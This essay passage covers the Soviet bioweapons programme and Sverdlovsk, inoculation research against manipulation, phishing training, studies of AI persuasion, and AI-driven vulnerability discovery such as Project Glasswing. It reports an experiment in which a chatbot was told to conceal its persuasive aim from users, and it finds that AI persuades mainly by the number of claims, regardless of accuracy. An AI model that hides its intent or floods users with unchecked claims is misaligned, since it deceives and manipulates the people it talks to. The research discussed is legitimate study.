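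It is also uncertain when the programme ended. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed, and ordered it to stop. The Spectator (January 1993) reported signs that people were disobeying him. Foreign aid programmes later gave outsiders access to Biopreparat's institutes, which had turned to legitimate work, but the three main military facilities stayed closed to them. Theriot's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes the 2012 history's judgement that the Ministry of Defence kept some ability to maintain the offensive programme, "to an unknown extent".

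### The accident at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because people sometimes catch anthrax from infected animals. But a military laboratory stood just upwind of the district where the victims had lived or worked, and Western governments suspected that it had released the spores.

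Pathologists in the city saw lung damage suggesting that the victims had inhaled spores. The security police confiscated the hospital records, but two of the doctors, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and notes. In 1992 Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak, said the military had caused it. That year the American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues interviewed survivors and victims' families. They found that on 2 April 1979 most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that animals had died farther along the same line.

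The accident gave outsiders good reason to suspect that a weapons programme existed, but they learned almost nothing from it about Biopreparat or the attempt to defeat vaccines and drugs. It also did not test that attempt, because it released an ordinary strain. In 2016 scientists read the microbe's genome from the preserved tissue and found no sign that anyone had engineered it.

Thirteen years passed between the outbreak and Yeltsin's admission. Kremlin documents that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* show that officials kept up the denial even after Pasechnik had defected. In December 1989 they decided to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk outbreak to natural causes. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov,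 objected that this would contradict every earlier statement that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry withdrew its wording the next day.

American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." British and American experts visited some of the institutes in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Ludgate notes that the Russian government under Vladimir Putin has returned to the Soviet claim that tainted meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

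### A contest in peacetime

At Hamburg and Ypres, the first use of a weapon prompted a countermeasure, whereas Soviet scientists changed their weapons in response to countermeasures that already existed. Western countries published their medical research and sold the resulting drugs openly, so the scientists could look for ways around them without waiting for a war. The single-blow argument depends on countermeasures arriving before the attacker has won, but an attacker with years to prepare may already have found ways around existing ones.

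Defenders can respond only if they know what the attacker has changed, and until 1989 Western governments knew too little. Pasechnik's defection showed that a capability can lose some of its secrecy without being used, much as John Walker's spying exposed American submarine tracking to the Soviets. But knowing that somebody is working on resistant strains is much less useful than knowing which drugs would still work. Measures that don't depend on this knowledge, such as respirators and isolating the sick, would have kept most of their value against an altered strain.

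Each side was also guessing about the other. After giving up its own programme, the United States kept sending the Soviet Union false reports, through a double agent, that it was secretly continuing. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971 and had stopped it by the middle of that year, shortly before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its own programme. The Soviet documents that Leitenberg has seen don't mention the reports, so nobody can say whether they influenced the decision. American intelligence had underestimated the Soviet programme, but it later made the opposite mistake with Iraq. Koblentz writes that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons before the 2003 invasion turned out to be wrong.

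Neither side could see how an altered strain would perform in a war. The Soviet armed forces had a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea, but no test there could reproduce a city with hospitals, frightened residents and officials who might close the roads. According to Sprinkel's (2015) review of *Living Weapons*, its author, Koblentz, considers the effects of biological weapons delayed, variable and unpredictable, unlike those of nuclear weapons. Western governments couldn't tell how well their vaccines would protect against such a strain, so neither side could learn from the other's failures as the German controllers and British bomber crews did every few nights in 1943.

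### A weapon nobody could threaten with

Deterring attacks might have justified weapons on this scale, but secrecy weakens deterrence, as Koblentz (2003) argues in *Pathogens as Weapons*. As with other secret weapons, a threat specific enough to be believed would help the defender prepare. The Soviet Union also could not have made any threat without admitting that it was violating the Convention.

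Sprinkel objects that Koblentz also describes defence against biological weapons as harder and more expensive than attack. If so, a warning should help the defender less, and the attacker should depend less on surprise. Sprinkel thinks this is a matter of degree, since a familiar disease is easier to prepare for than one nobody has seen. A strain altered to resist the usual drugs falls in between, because doctors may recognise the disease at once but find that their standard treatment fails. Rumours of such a strain might deter an enemy a little, but the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons whose existence nobody doubted.

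Secrecy also made the programme hard for the country's own leaders to control. According to Leitenberg, military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, and to the Politburo, the party's top committee. He also says the documents prove that Gorbachev knew about the programme while denying its existence to Western leaders. In November 1986 officials were already discussing a plan to destroy the stockpiles and keep everything else, but destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Few people knew enough about the programme to judge whether it was worth continuing, and most of those who did were running it.

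## Do people resist manipulation once they recognise it?

In the early 1960s the American psychologist William McGuire asked whether people could be vaccinated against persuasion. Some vaccines expose the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight off a stronger one later. McGuire thought that encountering a weak argument against a belief, together with its rebuttal, might similarly prepare someone to resist a stronger argument. He called this *inoculation*.

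In an experiment published in 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis chose beliefs that American students had probably never heard anyone dispute, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. The students prepared to defend some of these beliefs by working with arguments in their favour, and others by working with arguments against them and rebuttals of those arguments. Two days later they read attacks on the beliefs. Unattacked beliefs scored nearly 13 on a 15-point scale of agreement, while beliefs attacked without any preparation fell below 7. Supporting arguments hardly helped, but beliefs that the students had defended with rebuttals stayed above 10.

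Opinions on disputed topics may behave differently from beliefs about toothbrushing, but later research broadly supports McGuire. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which found that inoculation also protects people against arguments the training did not cover. A persuader who reveals one argument may therefore weaken others they have not used yet.

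The second main theory is the *persuasion knowledge model*, which the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. It holds that people learn over a lifetime how others try to influence them, and respond differently once they recognise a tactic. A shopper may think less of a salesman's compliment after realising that he says the same to everyone, but still buy the coat because it fits. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), earlier research suggests that revealing a persuader's intent changes people's responses when the intent is news to them, but adds little when it was already obvious.

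### Games and short videos

Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at Cambridge University, turned inoculation into an online game called Bad News. Players pose as producers of fake news and learn six common techniques, such as stirring up anger and impersonating experts. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol and colleagues (2020) had 196 people rate imitation tweets before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Belief in the false tweets fell 0.6 standard deviations more among the Bad News players. If the results follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of them became more sceptical of false tweets than the average Tetris player did. Scimex's *Could an online game help to discern fake news from real?* reports that 15 minutes of the game also increased resistance to real misinformation that had gone viral.

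In 2022 Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested videos of about 90 seconds on manipulation techniques, and also ran them as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, about 22,600 users answered a question about a manipulative headline. Those who had seen a video were about five percentage points more likely to identify the technique. This is a small gain from a cheap advertisement, and the question tested whether people could identify a technique, which is easier than resisting it.

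The protection also fades. In five experiments with 11,759 people, Maertens and colleagues reported in 2025 that the effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of games faded sooner. Reminders helped people keep what they had learned.

A 2023 meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation lowered belief in misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised belief in real information by 0.20. Inoculation had no significant effect on people's willingness to share misinformation. A later trial, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, found that one type of inoculation made people slightly better at recognising false claims against climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations, but did not help with the other kinds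 of statement in the test.

### Doubting true claims as well

Critics of these games say that players may simply become more suspicious of everything. To test this, researchers use *signal detection theory*, which grew out of work on radar. It separates how well someone can tell true from false (*discrimination*) from how readily they call anything true (*response bias*). Let *H* be the share of true headlines a person believes and *F* the share of false ones. A common measure of discrimination is:

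d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical reader who sees ten true and ten false headlines.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 4 | 1.1 |
| After training that improves discrimination | 8 | 2 | 1.7 |
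| After training that only increases doubt | 6 | 2 | 1.1 |

Both kinds of training halve belief in false headlines, so a study needs enough true headlines to tell the two kinds of training apart. Basol and colleagues used 18 false tweets and only three true ones.

In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 24 false tweets and eight true ones. Four teams of undergraduates at a Canadian university each ran their own version, with 353 students in all. Among those who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51. Their ability to tell the two apart did not improve. In one of the four versions, the game seemed to reduce belief in false tweets more than in true ones, but only just. An earlier re-analysis of studies of such games also found that players became more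 doubtful but no better at telling true from false.

Supporters of inoculation replied with a much larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in total. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious in general. Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the earlier re-analysis covered only eight studies. Van der Linden, who helped create Bad News, co-wrote the reply, so confirmation from independent researchers would be valuable.

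A different team, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), has since tested a related kind of training in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They taught some of their 749 American participants about 13 groups of persuasion strategies. One version of the lesson added a reminder that persuasive language does not make a claim false. Everyone then rated 20 claims on a seven-point scale. Average belief in true claims ranged only from 5.08 to 5.09 across the groups, so the lesson did not make people cynical.

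It did not help much either. With the reminder, the gap between the ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than without any lesson, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.42 points for claims on unfamiliar topics and almost nothing for familiar ones. The result was slightly better on a secondary measure, the chance that a participant would rate a true claim above a false one, which rose from 76 to 80 per cent. The benefit is probably real but small, so the criticism that inoculation only breeds doubt looks too strong, although it may apply to Bad News in some settings.

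### Phishing at a hospital

People in these experiments know that they are judging information, but at work they are usually busy with something else. *Phishing* emails take advantage of this to trick them into clicking a link that may steal a password or install malicious software. Many employers send harmless imitations to their staff and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analysed eight monthly phishing tests given to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American hospital group, in 2023. The hospital randomly assigned staff to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page when they clicked a phishing link. The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

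Which email people received affected whether they clicked far more than the training did. Fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, but 31 per cent clicked on one about vacation policy. In the first month 9.7 per cent of employees clicked. By the eighth month 56 per cent had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided seven emails before clicking on the eighth.

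Part of the reason is that employees completed only 24 per cent of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later than those who received one but did not finish. The lesson may have helped them, or they may have been more careful to begin with. The trial is therefore better evidence about the training that employers provide than about what a well-taught employee could do.

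The hospital's compulsory annual course did not seem to help either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found no benefit from training. In a smaller trial, Lain's group found that training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for failing future tests. This suggests that the benefit comes mostly from being reminded to be careful.

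Nearly all of these employees knew that phishing existed, but to resist a particular email they also had to notice that it was phishing while handling dozens of real ones. Knowing that a tactic exists therefore protects people much less than a patch protects software.

Even training that makes people less likely to click may not stop an attacker who needs only one click. In an office of 50 people who each have a 10 per cent chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 per cent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 per cent, the chance of at least one click is still 98.7 per cent. Filters and shared warnings can block copies of a reported email, but the attacker can use the same tactic in a new one.

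### Old frauds and new victims

In the nineteenth century, swindlers wrote to strangers about a rich man in a Spanish jail who would share his fortune with anyone who helped pay for his release. In 1898 the *New York Times* called this one of the oldest swindles known to the police. A century later, swindlers posing as Nigerian princes made much the same offer by email.

Public knowledge of a fraud can even save a swindler time. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2012 that an absurd story puts off everyone who would have seen through the fraud later, so the swindler spends time only on the likeliest victims. His argument rests on a mathematical model, and swindlers may tell absurd stories only because they copy one another. But the argument explains how a fraud that most people recognise can still be profitable when a message costs almost nothing to send.

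False news also relies on old methods. Guo and colleagues used AI to classify 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined between 2019 and 2024, in 51 languages. About 65 per cent appealed to authority, a similar share appealed to emotion and 30 per cent appealed to fear. These figures don't measure whether the appeals work, but they suggest that centuries of familiarity have not ended their use.

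Manipulation keeps working partly because people forget their training. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the benefit of security training disappeared after four or five months, and another in which it lasted only one month. There are also always new potential victims, such as children getting their first phones and immigrants encountering frauds that are common in their new country.

A simple calculation shows how hard it is to keep a population protected. Suppose that each month a campaign teaches a share *t* of the people who can't recognise a fraud, and that a share *f* of those who can either forget or leave and are replaced by newcomers. The protected share, *p*, stops changing when the gains equal the losses:

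t(1 − p) = fp, so p = t/(t + f)

A patched computer normally stays patched, but people who learn to resist manipulation can lose that protection. If a campaign teaches 5 per cent of unprotected people each month, and 20 per cent of protected people lose their protection each month, the protected share levels off at only a fifth of the population, however long the campaign runs. Protecting four fifths would require teaching 80 per cent of unprotected people every month.

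Some tactics still work on people who recognise them. A man may suspect that an online girlfriend who keeps asking for money is a fraud, yet pay because he can't bear to lose her. An employee may think an email about a traffic fine is probably fake but open it in case it's real.

### AI against debating champions

An AI system can be unusually persuasive without a new trick. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In most of the experiments, British volunteers rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The table gives the change in agreement compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

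| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same group of debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They learned to make more factual claims, but their small gain in persuasiveness could have been due to chance. The AI's lead disappeared only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and 12 with them.

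Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims in a conversation closely predicted how far people changed their minds. Accuracy seemed to matter little, and listeners mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up. The debaters knew how the AI worked but could not type fast enough to copy it, so its advantage over them did not depend on secrecy. The experiment did not test whether listeners who knew the method would have resisted it.

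The AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

### Labels and hidden motives

Telling people that a message comes from an AI seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages changed people's views by an average of 9.74 points, and the labels made no significant difference.

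Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a more revealing warning. In July 2026 they had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with an AI chatbot. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, and was instructed to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group received no warning, a second saw a prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

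Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a warning and by 13.1 with the label, but by only 6.3 among people who had read the instructions. The label added little to what people knew, since at least 98 per cent of every group realised that they were talking to an AI, but many had not known the chatbot's purpose. People who had read the instructions argued back more, and the persuasive effect was smaller for all 60 policies. This fits the persuasion knowledge model well.

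Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. If the results hold outside Britain, this requirement will do little to protect people from persuasion unless they also learn what the chatbot is trying to achieve.

About half of the effect remained even though people had read the instructions before the conversation. Recognising an attempt to persuade may not explain all of the reduction, because the warning also revealed an order to conceal, and some people may have been reacting to the dishonesty. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the warning may become less effective as people get used to seeing it. In real life, some people would also read the warning and refuse to chat, but the experiment could not measure this because everyone had to complete at least two rounds.

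### Do facts and arguments lose their power?

A good argument, unlike an exploit, works only if its target understands it. If someone changes their mind about a tax after seeing new figures, there may be no trick for them to discover. The figures will surprise them less the second time, but by then the persuader has already succeeded. To the extent that persuasion works this way, burn-on-use does not apply.

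In practice, persuasion by facts often also depends on the listener's ignorance. A persuader can present only the facts that support one side, and listeners who don't know this may mistake the selection for a fair summary. This may be why the chatbot lost half its effect when people learned its purpose, even though it argued with facts and evidence. False claims are even more vulnerable to exposure, because a fact-check can discredit them. But a listener who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check them all before the conversation ends.

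Arguments can also lose force if the audience hears rebuttals first. McGuire's experiments were about arguments rather than tricks, and his method of rebutting arguments in advance protects false beliefs as well as true ones. A tobacco company could use it to prepare smokers to resist a doctor's warnings.

The persuader's reputation may suffer even if the arguments remain sound. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. If they remember this, they may be harder for the campaign to persuade on other issues, much as the Germans would have stopped trusting the double agents after catching them in one important lie.

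The effect of a persuasive conversation also fades over time, even if nobody exposes the persuasion. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of their volunteers again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. This hardly matters if the persuader only wants to influence a single event soon afterwards, such as an election next week. A persuader who needs lasting support would have to talk to people again, and the researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

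## Could AI replace used-up attacks faster than defenders close them?

A persuader whose argument fails can try another a minute later, but the fourth premise of the single-blow argument is that an attacker who loses an exploit takes too long to find a new one. This premise was easier to believe when finding one good flaw could take a skilled team months. AI systems now find thousands of flaws in a few weeks. Defenders use the same systems to find and fix flaws, so it is not obvious which side gains.

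### A stock of usable attacks

A bakery that bakes 10 loaves a day, each fresh for three days, has about 30 fresh loaves at any time. An attacker's supply of usable attacks works the same way. If the attacker finds λ attacks a month and each stays usable for an average of *L* months, the stock *N* grows by λ and shrinks by *N*/*L* each month. It stops changing when the gains equal the losses:

λ = N/L, so N = λL

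The table shows what happens if AI doubles the attacker's rate of discovery, if defenders cut the lifetime of an attack from three months to one, and if both happen.

| | Found per month | Average lifetime | Stock | Average wait for a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 3 months | 30 | 3 days |
| AI doubles discovery | 20 | 3 months | 60 | 1.5 days |
| Defenders respond faster | 10 | 1 month | 10 | 3 days |
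| Both | 20 | 1 month | 20 | 1.5 days |

When both happen, the attacker has a third fewer attacks on hand than at the start but replaces a lost one twice as fast. That hurts an attacker who wants to use them all on the same day, but helps one who needs only a few working attacks at a time and wants to keep attacking for years.

Burn-on-use restricts an attacker only when the stock of working attacks is small compared with the number needed to win. An attacker who needs five at once will almost always have them if the stock averages 20. If it averages three and discoveries come at random, the attacker will have at least five only about 18 per cent of the time, and losing even one may delay the plan.

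Records from BUSBY, the private group whose exploits Ablon and Bogart studied, allow a rough check of the model. BUSBY produced 207 exploits in 14 years, or about 15 a year, with an average lifetime of 6.9 years. In the model, a group that starts with no exploits has λL(1 − e^(−t/L)) usable ones after *t* years, or about 89 for BUSBY. In 2016, 79 were still secret, and the status of another 24 was uncertain. This agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Ablon and Bogart estimated the lifetime from the same records.

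The model treats all attacks as interchangeable, but an attacker who wants to get into one particular power company may have no use for 30 exploits that work on online shops. The model also assumes there will always be more flaws to find.

### Are flaws sparse or dense?

In 2014 the American security specialists Bruce Schneier and Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix noticeably reduces the number left for attackers, and enough fixes could remove them all, but if they are dense, one more fix hardly matters.

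If an attacker secretly knows of 10 of a program's 100 flaws, and defenders find and fix 50 at random, the attacker can expect to lose five. If the program has 100,000 flaws instead, the expected loss is 0.005, so the attacker will almost certainly keep all 10.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes a contest between a strong defensive AI that finds a million weaknesses and a weaker offensive AI that finds only a thousand. The attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If both search at random, even a defender who has fixed 99.9 per cent of all the weaknesses leaves a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the attacker's thousand still works. But if the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one can find, the attacker has no weaknesses left to use. Real searches probably fall in between, since different systems often find the same easy weaknesses but not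 always the same hard ones.

The overlap between searches can help estimate how many flaws there are. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Similarly, if two teams find *a* and *b* flaws, and *m* of these are the same, the total is roughly *ab*/*m*. If each team finds 100 flaws, the estimated total is 500 when they share 20 and 10,000 when they share only one. The estimate is too low when both teams use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws. The researcher who was the eleventh to report a flaw in an online store therefore had no reason to think the store was nearly free of flaws.

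Most specialists lean towards the view that vulnerabilities are dense, meaning that software contains a very large number of them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that people keep finding flaws at a rate consistent with an infinite supply, though the supply is probably finite. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) calls most modern software "dense" with vulnerabilities and considers it impractical to find and fix them all.

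The browser Firefox has since provided a good test. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as highly severe, almost a fifth as many flaws of that severity as it had fixed in all of 2025. Soon afterwards, Mozilla found and fixed 271 more flaws while testing a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. The first search had evidently found only a small fraction of the flaws. Testing the repaired browser with an even stronger model will make it clearer whether the second search found nearly all the rest.

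Defenders may be able to exhaust the flaws in a small, carefully maintained program long before they exhaust those in a browser. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. These results support this possibility, but five findings are too few to show that curl is nearly free of vulnerabilities.

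### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model to fix important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

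Anthropic also reports a result from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's "cyber ranges", which are simulated attacks with many steps. The result matters because an attacker who has found flaws must still turn them into working exploits and combine them. The simulations may still be easier than attacking a real network whose owners notice the intruder and respond.

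Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. In the table, the May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The November figures come from the dashboard where Anthropic (2026) tracks the findings.

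| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled, but the number not known to be patched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. In those five months, maintainers fixed roughly 100 flaws a month, while Anthropic reported about 650 a month and its models found about 2,800 possible flaws a month. The growth in possible flaws is approximate because the November total includes those found by models other than Mythos Preview.

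Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Most of the reports were recent, and the company usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were also overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic also says that the time independent reviewers need to confirm flaws limits how fast it can report them. Yet only 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws reported by November had gone through outside security firms first. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to the maintainers, so some of those may be false alarms.

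Companies that fix their own code can move much faster because they don't have to write to a volunteer maintainer and wait for an answer. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security product used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

### How reliable are these counts?

Anthropic sells the models whose success it reports. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the data "fishy", rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that outsiders cannot check the details. Anthropic has since published more details, but they resolve only some of these doubts.

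Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws by November and confirmed 94 per cent as real. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes flaws that somebody had already reported or that the maintainers will not fix. Anthropic also prioritises the flaws that look most serious, so the other 31,590 may contain more false alarms.

In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, by Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger, which lists findings one by one. The dashboard counted 421 flaws as patched, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The paper also found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way.

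These problems cast doubt on the exact numbers, but not on the general rise in discovery. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The count for June 2026 was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI says greater interest in looking for flaws may explain part of the rise.

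### Fourteen attacked flaws out of 1,061

Attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that AI has found. Garrity (2026), in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent, compared with VulnCheck's figure of 1.4 per cent for all flaws. With only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere from half to one and a half times the general rate.

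The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The general figure is the number of flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2026, divided by the number published in that period, although some of the attacked flaws were from earlier years. The figure for AI-found flaws is the share of one group that came under attack. Many flaws in that group had been public only briefly, and among flaws that attackers do exploit, the median delay between publication and the first known attack was 80 days.

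The larger difficulty is that a flaw gets onto the list only if somebody finds it with AI, reports it and says that AI helped. People who do this are nearly always trying to get the flaw fixed, so the maintainers often have a patch ready before attackers hear about it. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI keeps quiet, and if a victim later discovers the attack, the public record may not mention AI. The 1.3 per cent figure therefore measures how often attackers exploit flaws that defenders found first, and is almost no help in estimating how many flaws attackers have found themselves.

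Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that only 126 of the Glasswing findings had entered the public catalogue by the time of Garrity's study, and that attackers had exploited one. Garrity concludes that, for now, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws before its makers do. The data fit this conclusion, but they would look the same if an attacker were successfully exploiting flaws in secret.

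Other evidence suggests that attackers have gained less from AI so far than the number of discoveries might imply. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, found that most attacks known to involve AI in the first half of 2026 added it to existing methods and still needed people to run them. This finding, too, covers only attacks that somebody noticed.

### Faster searches and slow repairs

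Even if AI speeds up both sides' searches for flaws equally, the effects don't cancel out, because after a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a patch and the owners of the machines have to install it, which often takes weeks or months.

Let *D* be the average time before a defender finds a flaw that the attacker already has, and *R* the time needed to write and install the patch. The lifetime of an attack is then *D* + *R*. If AI makes both sides' searches *k* times faster, the attacker finds *k*λ attacks a month, while *D* falls to *D*/*k*:

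N = kλ(D/k + R) = λD + kλR

The speed-up cancels in the first term but not in the second. The table uses λ = 10 a month and *D* = 12 months. An *R* of two months is roughly the sum of the two weeks Anthropic gives as the average time to patch a serious flaw and the 43 days organisations typically took to fix flaws under attack.

| Speed of both sides' searches | Stock if repair takes 2 months | Stock if repair takes half a month |
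|---|---|---|
| As before | 140 | 125 |
| 4 times as fast | 200 | 140 |
| 10 times as fast | 320 | 170 |

If both sides search faster, the attacker therefore ends up with more usable attacks unless repair speeds up too. The calculation counts an attack as fully usable until the last patch is installed, although it works against fewer targets as patches are installed. It would also overstate the number of usable attacks in a program with few flaws, because the attacker would find new flaws more slowly as they ran out.

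Repair is harder to speed up because a bad patch, like the CrowdStrike update of 2024, can do as much harm as an attack. A hospital can't restart its computers every hour to install the latest fix, and somebody has to judge whether an update will interfere with other equipment. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that AI could help by testing updates in advance and working through long lists of routine fixes. It adds that faster technology may help defenders more than attackers, since patching is often so slow. But organisations would still have to let the AI make changes, and many may prefer to keep a slow human check.

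### Who gains in the long run?

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, from Georgetown University, reviews nine existing arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. It finds 44 ways in which AI might affect the contest and concludes that no single answer covers them all. It predicts that AI will shorten the life of attack capabilities but also make this matter less to attackers, because an attacker who can create an exploit when it is needed has no reason to store one that may expire. Other preparations, such as setting up online identities that pass as real people, could remain slow.

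Withers argues that running costs may come to favour attackers. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run again, so a defender can use it everywhere. The most capable AI finds more the longer it runs, but it also costs more. If a thorough search of one program costs $10,000, a company that depends on 1,000 programs would have to spend $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just five of them for $50,000.

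But defenders can share the cost. One search and one patch can protect every customer who installs the update, so each company need not search all 1,000 programs itself. Withers also notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. The cost argument is therefore strongest for the newest and most expensive models, and for software that only one organisation uses and nobody else will pay to check. Withers thinks there is strong evidence that AI benefits defenders, but he gives the opposite case more space because it would be so dangerous if it came true.

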